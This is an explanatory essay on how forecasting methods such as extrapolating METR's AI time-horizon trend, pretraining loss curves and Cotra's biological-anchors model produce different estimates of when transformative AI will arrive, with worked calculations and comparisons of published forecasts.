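# How the choice of forecasting method shapes estimates of when transformative AI will arrive

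## What a timeline estimate is and how a method produces one

An AI timeline estimate is a forecast of the year in which artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone. A full estimate is a probability distribution over years, but most people who repeat one give only the midpoint. Much of this work forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Academics, forecasting platforms and AI companies publish these estimates, and governments and funders use them to judge how soon they need to be ready. The field is young, and there is little to check its forecasts against. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists a lack of resolved forecasts, meaning those whose outcomes are already known, among the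 field's weaknesses.

The dates differ widely, even among forecasts made in the same year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives 2050 as the experts' median for artificial general intelligence. The institute surveyed LEAP, its standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and forecasters, in April and May. On 10 November the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, gave 2027 as its date for an AI that makes a company's human researchers unnecessary, assuming nobody deliberately slows development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Later that month, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reported a median of 2040 for "full automation" from Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind.

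The three dates span 23 years, partly because they are for three different events. An AI that can run a laboratory's research programme might not be able to do a nurse's job, and LEAP's target, unlike the AI Futures Project's, has to be on sale at a tolerable price. It is harder to say how much the forecasters would disagree if they all forecast the same event. They also used different methods and had different information (the LEAP experts answered half a year before the other two), and some may be more impressed by recent AI than others.

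### Which event the date belongs to

Transformative AI is the broadest of the usual forecasting targets. Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy defined it in 2016 by comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions. It is hard to judge when that definition has been met, so later forecasters have often used more measurable ones. Sarma and colleagues mention a tenfold acceleration in economic growth and the automation of a substantial fraction of cognitive labour. These two events could easily happen years apart.

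Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work", without specifying what counts as such work or how much of it is "most". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) plans for a system that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The LEAP definition requires less skill but more breadth. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, and must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour to run. The LEAP panellists forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists, rather than when it would exist.

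The largest surveys of AI researchers, by Katja Grace and colleagues, use two other targets. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour (FAOL) has arrived when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The researchers' median date for FAOL is decades later than their median for HLMI, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to FAOL requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Respondents may have interpreted the question that way, but the definition covers only what machines could do. An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the name HLMI for a much lower bar, machines that can do most professions about as well as a typical person.

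The AI Futures Project uses narrower milestones and defines two of them by what a company would choose. An Automated Coder exists once a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A Superhuman AI Researcher, the milestone behind the 2027 date, exists once a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than have the best human research team in the world with no AI. A later milestone is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

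A definition can specify an ability precisely without saying whether the ability must be in use or have changed anything. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. In the first, a capability exists, probably inside the company that built it and perhaps without anyone outside knowing. In the second, deployment, people build the capability into widely used products and workflows. The third, social change, begins when the effects on productivity, jobs, security or geopolitics become large enough to measure. The Automated Coder belongs to the first stage and transformative AI to the last. LEAP's AGI falls between the first two because it has to be on sale.

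The lags between the stages may be long. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity. But ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, and a sufficiently capable AI might speed up its own adoption. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, a claim compatible with the AI Futures Project's date. Computer scientists mostly forecast the first stage and economists the last, so a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

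### Reading the distribution

Once the target event is defined, a forecaster can state a timeline estimate by picking a year and giving the probability that the event will have happened by then, or by picking a probability and giving the year. In the second case the year is called a quantile, and the 50% quantile is the median. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in February 2026 forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus gave, on average, a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033, with AGI defined by four conditions specific to that platform. This implies a 25% chance that AGI arrives between those two dates. The remaining 50% falls after 2033, but these two numbers don't show how far after.

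A forecast's late tail can stretch much further from the median than its early tail. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. Lifland has since revised these figures, but they illustrate the lopsided shape: the 10% date is five years before the median, while the 90% date is more than fifty years after it. The distribution is lopsided because the event cannot happen in the past but has no latest possible date. If current techniques stall for some unforeseen reason, it could arrive at almost any later time. Somebody who hears only "2032" will not guess that Lifland also gave a 10% chance to a date after 2085.

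A late median can hide an early risk in the same way. Alongside the 2040 median for full automation, Erdil gave a chance of around 20% to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AI more competent than any human expert. In the same conversation, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance above 50%. According to Patel, the two agreed that this is not a huge difference. Their headline dates suggest a much larger disagreement, and the probabilities are more useful to anyone deciding what to do in the next three years.

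Some medians also assume that the event will happen, or that it will happen this century. The LEAP figure of 2050 is the median date if AGI, by the panel's definition, exists before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. The quartiles on the same assumption are 2039 and 2065. Once the 80% is factored in, the chance of AGI by 2050 is nearer 40% than 50%, and it reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065. This calculation is rough, because the panel's median probability and median date need not describe any one person's view.

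The mode is the single most likely year. In a distribution with a long right tail it comes before the median, and news reports have confused the two. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) built the scenario in *AI 2027* around their modal year at the time, though their medians were somewhat later. When the group released a new model in December 2025, The Guardian, The Independent and other papers compared the old mode with the new model's output and reported a delay. Part of that delay came only from comparing two different statistics. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) describes another statistic that readers mistake for a median, the date a model produces when every parameter is set to its median value. The true median is the middle result of thousands of runs with different parameter values, and the two can differ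 significantly.

A timeline estimate needs a probability as well as a date. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* discusses a prediction whose probability is unclear. Some of Anthropic's statements about early 2027, such as "we expect", suggest a probability above 50%, but others read differently, so it is hard to say what would count against the prediction.

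### The five parts of an estimate

Any timeline estimate, however informal, has five parts: a target, some evidence, a rule that turns the evidence into a date, the rule's parameters, and any adjustment the forecaster makes to the result by judgment. The parameters are numbers that somebody has to measure or judge.

The AI Futures Project's work on the Automated Coder is a convenient example because the group writes all five down. For most of 2026 the main evidence was a series of measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, of their time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability. In its plainest version the rule is to count how many times the time horizon must double to reach the level an Automated Coder needs, and to multiply that count by the time one doubling takes:

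years to target = doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ current horizon)

The group's model lets the curve bend, but the plain version is enough to show how parameters affect the estimate. The doubling time is more or less measured, while the required horizon is a judgment, since no Automated Coder exists to measure. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo, impressed by a new model, cut the requirement from three years of human work to one in April 2026. Dividing the requirement by three removes about 1.6 doublings. At Kokotajlo's estimate of four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months, with the rule and the measurements unchanged.

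The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) states that only some of its parameters rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. It also reports that Lifland's version of the model gave a median of late 2030, which Lifland then moved to mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. Kokotajlo instinctively felt that the model's dates were too late but mostly deferred to them.

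Choosing a method, as the term is used here, means choosing a rule. Forecasters often use the word more loosely. In August 2026 the same group, having grown unhappy with time horizons, announced "more methods" for estimating when the Automated Coder will arrive. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to the target, or whether any finite one does. The group added revenue and coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up a company's engineers. On the five-part scheme these are new evidence, but the rule is the same, since the forecaster still extrapolates a growing quantity to a threshold.

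The rule also affects which evidence can change the estimate, however, and this is the main reason the choice of method matters. If the rule is to extend a curve of time horizons, a new measurement of time horizons changes the estimate, but a century of economic growth figures does not, unless the forecaster brings them in at the adjustment stage. If the rule is to count how often past technologies met their promoters' hopes, a startling new model changes almost nothing, because it adds at most one case to the count. Two people can therefore agree on every fact in the news when only one of them has a reason to change the date. They can even agree on how the curve will continue and still disagree about the date. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that some people with long timelines expect fast progress on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability,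 but doubt that benchmarks track what matters.

This distinction overlaps with an older one between the inside view and the outside view. Forecasters taking the inside view reason from the particulars of the case, such as how fast chips are improving or what still stops an AI from doing research unaided. Those taking the outside view set the particulars aside and ask how similar cases turned out. Kokotajlo dislikes the label "inside-viewy" for the AI Futures Model, but holds that such a detailed model is appropriate only after one has dealt with simpler questions, such as whether AGI is possible and whether serious experts take it seriously. Most estimates mix the two views, and forecasters often bring in the outside view late. Lifland, for example, moved the model's date later to allow for undiscovered mistakes, partly because the group's previous model had given dates that now looked too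 early. This is outside-view reasoning, since it draws on how such models tend to fail and would apply whatever the new one contained.

### Five methods

Trend extrapolation extends a measured series, such as time horizon or revenue, until it reaches a level that represents the target. The biological-anchors method projects how much computation developers can afford and estimates the year when that amount will meet a requirement derived from the human brain or biological evolution. Economic growth models project world output or the share of work that machines do, and a related approach infers investors' expectations from prices such as interest rates. Expert surveys and forecasting panels collect probabilities from many people and report the median. The reference-class method measures how often comparable past cases succeeded, such as the number of similar research goals reached per decade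 of trying, and uses that frequency as the probability for AI.

Surveys don't quite fit the five-part scheme. Their rule is little more than taking a median, and their evidence is whatever respondents have in mind, which may include results from the other four methods. Some forecasts also combine methods. The AI Futures Model fits a trend to time horizons, uses it to estimate how much computation an Automated Coder would need, and simulates how much automated research would speed up further research. A person may then adjust the result by a year or two.

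## Trend extrapolation: fitting a curve and extending it

In trend extrapolation, a forecaster picks a metric, estimates it for each AI model, and fits a curve to those estimates against the models' release dates. The forecaster then chooses a target value and reads off the date when the curve reaches it. Forecasters disagree mostly about the shape of the curve and the target value. Since the spring of 2026, the metric has also been a problem, because the best-known set of tests has become too easy for the newest models.

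That metric is METR's time horizon, which has two advantages over an ordinary benchmark score. A score can't exceed 100%, so any curve fitted to it must eventually flatten, however good the models become, whereas tasks can always be made longer. The time horizon is also measured in hours of human work, which makes it at least conceivable to say how long a horizon an AI would need to replace an engineer.

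### Measuring a time horizon

Version 1.1 of METR's suite has 228 self-contained tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program scores the answers. In two examples from the news site The Decoder, training a classifier takes a person around 45 minutes, and training an image model that resists adversarial inputs takes about four hours. METR gets these durations by paying professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can and taking the geometric mean of the successful attempts. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the times are probably longer than an expert at work would need, and closer to those of a new hire or a freelancer, because the testers lack the context that someone doing the job every day would have.

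Each AI model then attempts every task six times. METR fits a logistic curve relating the model's chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t

A more capable model has a higher α, and β measures how steeply success falls with each doubling of task length. When p is one half, the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2 to the power α/β. The 80% horizon, taken from the same curve at p = 0.8, is shorter.

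A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, which the AI usually finishes several times faster. The AI's chance of success varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of roughly two and a quarter hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

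The human times are less certain than the chart makes them look, especially for long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and the rest are estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous analyst on the forum LessWrong, carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, which would shift the forecast date by about five months at the recent pace. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, because multiplying every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger testers, which would affect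 the slope.

### From a horizon to a date

METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date, which assumes that the horizon grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. The first results, in March 2025, gave a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. Version 1.1 gives 196 days for the whole period, or about six and a half months, though METR still rounds it to seven. The doubling time is 131 days (4.3 months) for models released since 2023, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days, and 89 days for models released since 2024.

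Some of this speed-up comes from the change in tasks. On the older suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. When METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It considers the new suite better overall, but had no rigid rule for choosing its tasks.

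These rates can be applied to a starting horizon of 16 hours in March 2026, which is roughly METR's estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is log₂(167 ÷ 16) = 3.4 doublings away. A year is about 2,000 hours, which is 7.0 doublings away.

| Assumed doubling time | Reaches a work-month | Reaches a work-year |
|---|---|---|
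| 7 months (trend since 2019) | 24 months, March 2028 | 49 months, April 2030 |
| 4.3 months (trend since 2023) | 15 months, June 2027 | 30 months, September 2028 |
| 2.9 months (trend since 2024) | 10 months, January 2027 | 20 months, November 2027 |
| 4.3 months, each doubling 10% shorter than the last | 13 months, April 2027 | 22 months, January 2028 |

The first three rows use the same metric, kind of curve and target. They differ only in how far back the forecaster looks, but their dates for a work-year are 29 months apart. The starting value matters less. METR's 95% interval for Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. At 4.3 months per doubling, the work-year is 34 months away if we start from the low end and 22 months away if we start from the high end.

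The last row is a superexponential curve, on which the doublings speed up. If the first takes 4.3 months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before, then n doublings take 43 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. That total is always less than 43 months, so the curve passes every finite horizon by October 2029. An infinite horizon means only that the AI succeeds at least half the time on tasks of any length. An AI that could do everything people do might well meet that condition, but a plain exponential never reaches an infinite horizon. AI that speeds up AI research would also shorten the doublings.

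Progress may also slow. It sped up recently partly because companies devoted a larger share of their computing power to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. They can't keep multiplying that share. If the 4.3-month rate lasted one more year and the seven-month rate then returned, the work-year would be 41 months away.

### The dispute over the curve

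METR compared three curves for models released up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. It also rejected a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that begins like an exponential but later slows and flattens towards a ceiling. METR saw no sign that growth had begun to slow, and with data from only the early part of such a curve, small changes in the measurements produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

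In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted a sigmoid to METR's horizons for 15 models, each the best of its time, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*). In their fit, the curve had already passed its inflection point, on 6 June 2025. The mean squared error was 27.37 for their sigmoid and 339.93 for METR's exponential, which correspond to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes, respectively.

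The comparison favours the sigmoid, as Ge and colleagues point out. They fitted it by minimising squared error in the horizon, the same measure used to score both curves, while METR minimised squared error in the horizon's logarithm. Errors in minutes also depend mostly on the latest few models, whose horizons are longest. Both curves were tested only on the data used to fit them. Ge and colleagues call continued exponential growth plausible and say they aim to show how fragile such forecasts are, not to make a rigorous one of their own.

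Later measurements allow a better test of the simple sigmoid, because a sigmoid's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection. METR's estimates on either side of the June 2025 inflection were 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April, and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released in July, which puts the ceiling near three and a half hours. In December 2025, METR measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 4.8 hours on the same suite, though the interval was wide enough to include the ceiling. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. Mythos Preview followed at 16 hours or more. These last two results come from version 1.1, which gives higher values for recent models, so the ceiling needs adjusting. Version 1.1's figures for o3 and GPT-5 would put it around five and a half hours, still well below the bottom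 of Mythos Preview's interval, so the sigmoid was wrong within months.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a second model, which is harder to dismiss. It treats an AI's ability as the product of two sigmoids, one for the base model and one for reasoning. Reasoning means training a model to work through a problem in writing before it answers, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024. They prove that a product of evenly spaced sigmoids grows exponentially until the first inflection, then more and more slowly as each component levels off, and flattens after the last. A series of separate inventions can therefore look like one smooth exponential as long as new ones keep arriving. When the model is fitted to METR's data, the inflection for base models falls in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. Its projection stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then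 levels off. Whether AI progress actually levels off depends on whether there is another advance as large as reasoning, and Ge and colleagues say they can't tell that from their data.

It is fairer to compare curves by how well they predict later data not used to fit them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this in April with eight curves and four metrics. For time horizons, the researchers fitted each curve to models released up to January 2024, scored its predictions for the following six months, then added the next model and repeated this. The other three metrics were the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale; an index of mathematics tests; and WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools.

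Progress had sped up on three of the four metrics. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described the data best (for time horizons, the lines are straight in the logarithm). The line for reasoning models starts higher and climbs two to three times as fast. The fourth metric, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, although it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well on any one metric, and Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate.

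This is good evidence that something changed in 2024, but it is less useful for predicting a date several years away. A curve that predicts well for six months may still be badly wrong over four years. None of the eight curves has a ceiling, so the test could not have favoured a sigmoid. The three metrics that accelerated also rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best.

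All of these curves treat a doubling of the time horizon as the same amount of progress wherever it happens. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this in October with METR's 228 tasks and 26 AIs. In METR's logistic formula, difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human takes. They instead estimated the shape from the data and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. Their estimates also predicted held-out results better than the logistic formula did.

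Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and their result does not obviously favour later dates. In version 1.1, GPT-4 had a horizon of under 4 minutes in March 2023, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour in February 2025, and Opus 4.5 reached more than five hours late that year. Much of the growth in the first two years was across the range where difficulty rises slowly with task length. Growth in 2025 was faster even though difficulty rose more steeply, so the underlying improvement probably accelerated more than the chart suggests. Nobody has measured how difficulty rises between a 16-hour task and a 2,000-hour one, and another flat stretch or a steep one would change the dates in the table.

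### What happened when the tests ran out

In February 2026, weeks after releasing version 1.1, METR (2026) wrote in a progress report that the enlarged task suite was nearly saturated. Fitting a logistic curve to find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time requires failures as well as successes. Mythos Preview succeeded so often that this length fell among the longest tasks, and only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. With so few long tasks, the analyst's choices affect the estimate more. In March, METR (2026) reported in a research note that correcting one mistake in its statistical model had lowered the newest models' horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier models. On 8 May, it added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite.

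The forecasts from the exponential and from Ge and colleagues' two-part model were due to diverge in July, but by then researchers could no longer have used the suite to tell the two apart.

METR responded by building longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published on 20 November, also includes more open-ended work. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, describes some capabilities as still improving exponentially but reports weaker results on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This kind of judgment matters for research,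 but a single curve fitted to coding tasks doesn't measure it.

Other forecasters have turned to different metrics, including the AI Futures Project, which now estimates the Automated Coder's arrival date in three ways. The most discussed new metric is pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it does so. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words, and its loss on the fourth is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Pretraining loss, also known as log-perplexity, is the average of this value over many words (strictly tokens, the fragments models divide text into).

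On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers compare their models by log-perplexity, and published OpenAI's own record. Two days later, METR fitted a line with one break to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a part of OpenAI's code that the company had held out of training. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year before the break and about 17% a year after it.

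Extending this new line gives a forecast of very rapid progress, but less than a year of data is weak support for it. Another LessWrong contributor, gw (2026), argues instead in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then collected two years of research gains at once. If so, much of the steep part comes from delayed gains, and the slope should ease once they run out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions further reasons for doubt: OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the held-out sample is small, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz considers that last explanation possible but unlikely.

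The loss data also bear on Ge and colleagues' two-part model. OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed from GPT-4 in 2023 to GPT-5.2 almost three years later, roughly as expected if base models had levelled off. It then started falling again faster than before, which is impossible for a sigmoid past its inflection point.

A forecaster who had relied on loss in 2025 would have missed most of that period's progress. Loss barely changed while METR's estimate of the time horizon rose from under 4 minutes for GPT-4 to more than three and a half hours for GPT-5. Those gains came mainly from reinforcement learning and reasoning. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but stresses that it does not depend on reinforcement learning at all.

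In 2026 the two kinds of metric differed in the opposite direction. The loss curve bends sharply, but ECI and METR's own capability index, MCI, show no such break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's hypothesis that the gap arises because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs. METR proposed this in a note that had less review than its usual reports.

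### Choosing the threshold

Even a perfect curve gives no date until the forecaster chooses a threshold for transformative AI. On an exponential curve, if the true threshold is ten times the assumed one, the date is 3.3 doublings later, which is 14 months at the recent rate and 23 at the old one. More measurements of current models won't reduce this error. The threshold matters less on the superexponential curve in the table, because that curve passes every longer task length within 21 months of reaching a work-year.

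Forecasters have mostly chosen thresholds by asking how long a task an AI must be able to complete before a company could do without its engineers. A threshold also needs a success rate, because a task of a given length is easier to complete 50% of the time than 80% of the time. When Kokotajlo and colleagues lowered Kokotajlo's requirement from three years of work to one, they were using an 80% success rate.

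METR gives several reasons why an eight-hour horizon would not let an AI take over jobs made up of eight-hour days. Employees know their project and their colleagues, whereas the tasks METR uses to measure horizons require no such background. Most jobs also involve other people and have no automatic test of success, and AI agents do worse on messier tasks. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with horizons of different lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Each order of magnitude adds about 3.3 doublings. A threshold for transformative AI would have to cover much more than software, so the trend could reach it years later than a threshold for an Automated Coder.

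Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the length of real tasks that models complete at OpenAI and Google with horizons estimated from the models' ECI scores. At 80% success, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or nearly two years at 4.3 months each. Naam finds that the factor is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. If so, real work has a longer doubling time, and a forecaster can't correct the date by moving the threshold, which only adds a fixed delay. Part of the gap may come from the conversion, since turning ECI scores into horizons of this length means extrapolating beyond the range that METR could measure well.

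The choice is even harder with pretraining loss, because its unit has no connection to human work. No level of log-perplexity obviously marks the point at which a model could run a laboratory, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level. To get a date from the loss curve, a forecaster would first have to relate loss to something like time horizon or research output, using the few models for which both loss and that measure are known.

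## Biological anchors: comparing the compute required with the compute available

The biological-anchors method bases its threshold on biology, whereas trend extrapolation leaves the forecaster to choose one. Brains are proof that general intelligence is possible, so the forecaster estimates how much computation went into making a brain, assumes that training a comparable AI needs a related amount, and works out when a developer could afford it.

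Ajeya Cotra developed the best-known version as a researcher at Open Philanthropy. The draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), gave a median near 2050. Cotra warned in a covering note, *Draft report on AI timelines*, that the numbers were "very much in flux". Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, described the report in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) as the landmark timelines forecast of the early 2020s, but judged its headline date about twenty years too late.

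Cotra forecast when somebody could afford to train a single model whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. That date might be earlier or later than the arrival of transformative AI. Cotra measured computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as adding two numbers. The amounts are so large that forecasters compare them in orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten. One of the largest training runs before 2020 was for DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II. It took about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million.

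### From a brain to a training run

The calculation starts with the brain's computing speed. An earlier study for Open Philanthropy drew on consultations with more than 30 experts and compared four ways to estimate how many FLOP per second would match the brain's abilities. Cotra chose a median of 10¹⁵, with wide uncertainty in both directions. Machines usually use more energy than their natural counterparts, often 10 to 1,000 times as much, so Cotra assumed that a transformative model would need ten times the brain's figure, or 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. For a language model, that is three or four words, according to Epoch AI.

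The next step is to estimate the number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. Neural networks typically perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input. At human speed, a model might process between one input every ten seconds and ten inputs a second. These ranges imply 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters. Cotra's median was 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain.

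Bigger models need more training examples. Cotra assumed that the number of examples grows a little more slowly than the number of parameters, which gives about 10¹³ examples for a model of this size. The length of each example depends on the effective horizon length: how much subjective time has to pass before anyone can tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. When a model predicts the next word, the feedback comes almost at once. When it learns to handle a customer's phone call, the feedback might take minutes. The full formula is

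training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

where F is the FLOP per subjective second, H is the horizon in subjective seconds, P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of examples, with α at about 0.8. Multiplying the central values gives roughly 10²⁹ FLOP for each second of horizon. Cotra multiplied whole probability distributions, which gave somewhat higher medians.

Cotra called the horizon the biggest source of uncertainty and let it range from one second to 32 years. A horizon of seconds might be enough, because predicting what comes next could teach a model concepts that it can use in long tasks with little further training. But natural selection acted on brains over whole generations, and an ability such as mastering a new job over several months may need training examples that last for months. Cotra split the range into three hypotheses and put the most weight on the middle one,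 because researchers can often break long tasks into shorter ones or find early signs of success.

### Six anchors

These three neural-network hypotheses carry most of the weight, but Cotra added three others.

| Anchor | Basis | Median training FLOP with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized model, 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
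| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized model, 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized model, 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animals' neural computation since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these is enough | | | 10% |

The lifetime anchor multiplies 10¹⁵ FLOP per second by a billion seconds to get 10²⁴ FLOP, only ten times what AlphaStar used. Cotra raised this a thousandfold, partly because AI models need far more data than children do; GPT-3 was trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of text. Even then, the anchor implied a good chance that companies could already train a transformative model for $1 billion or less. None had, which Cotra took as evidence against low requirements. She therefore ruled out anything below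 AlphaStar's level and discounted amounts up to 10²⁷ FLOP, which raised the lifetime median to 10²⁸.

The evolution anchor estimates the total computation performed by our ancestors' nervous systems over the course of evolution. Cotra assumed that our average ancestor had about as much brainpower as a nematode, which she put at 10,000 FLOP per second, and that 10²¹ such creatures were alive at any moment. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, they would have performed 10⁴¹ FLOP.

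The genome anchor assumes the brain's processing speed but only 750 million parameters, because the genome contains compact instructions for building a brain. Cotra was sceptical and checked the anchor against mice, whose genome is about the same size. By the same reasoning, a model that learned new video games as well as a person would have cost about $2.25 million to train, yet nobody had built one.

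### Where the curves cross

The second half of the model projects how much compute a developer can afford. Karnofsky estimated in *Forecasting transformative AI* that training a brain-sized model on the hardest human tasks in 2021 would have cost around a million trillion dollars, far more than the world's total wealth.

Epoch AI lists the rates Cotra chose for the three trends that close the gap. Better algorithms halve the compute required every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor. The price of compute halves every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025 until it reaches 1% of the largest country's GDP.

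The table applies these trends only to the medium-horizon median. It starts with a $1 billion training run in 2025 and assumes that better algorithms halve the compute required every two and a half years. It also assumes that the largest economy's GDP was $21 trillion in 2020 and grows by 3% a year.

| Year | Largest run | FLOP per dollar | Compute available | Compute required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
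| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| 2035 | $32 billion | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10²⁹ | 2 × 10³³ |
| 2045 | $440 billion | 1 × 10²⁰ | 4 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10³² |
| 2050 | $510 billion | 4 × 10²⁰ | 2 × 10³² | 3 × 10³¹ |

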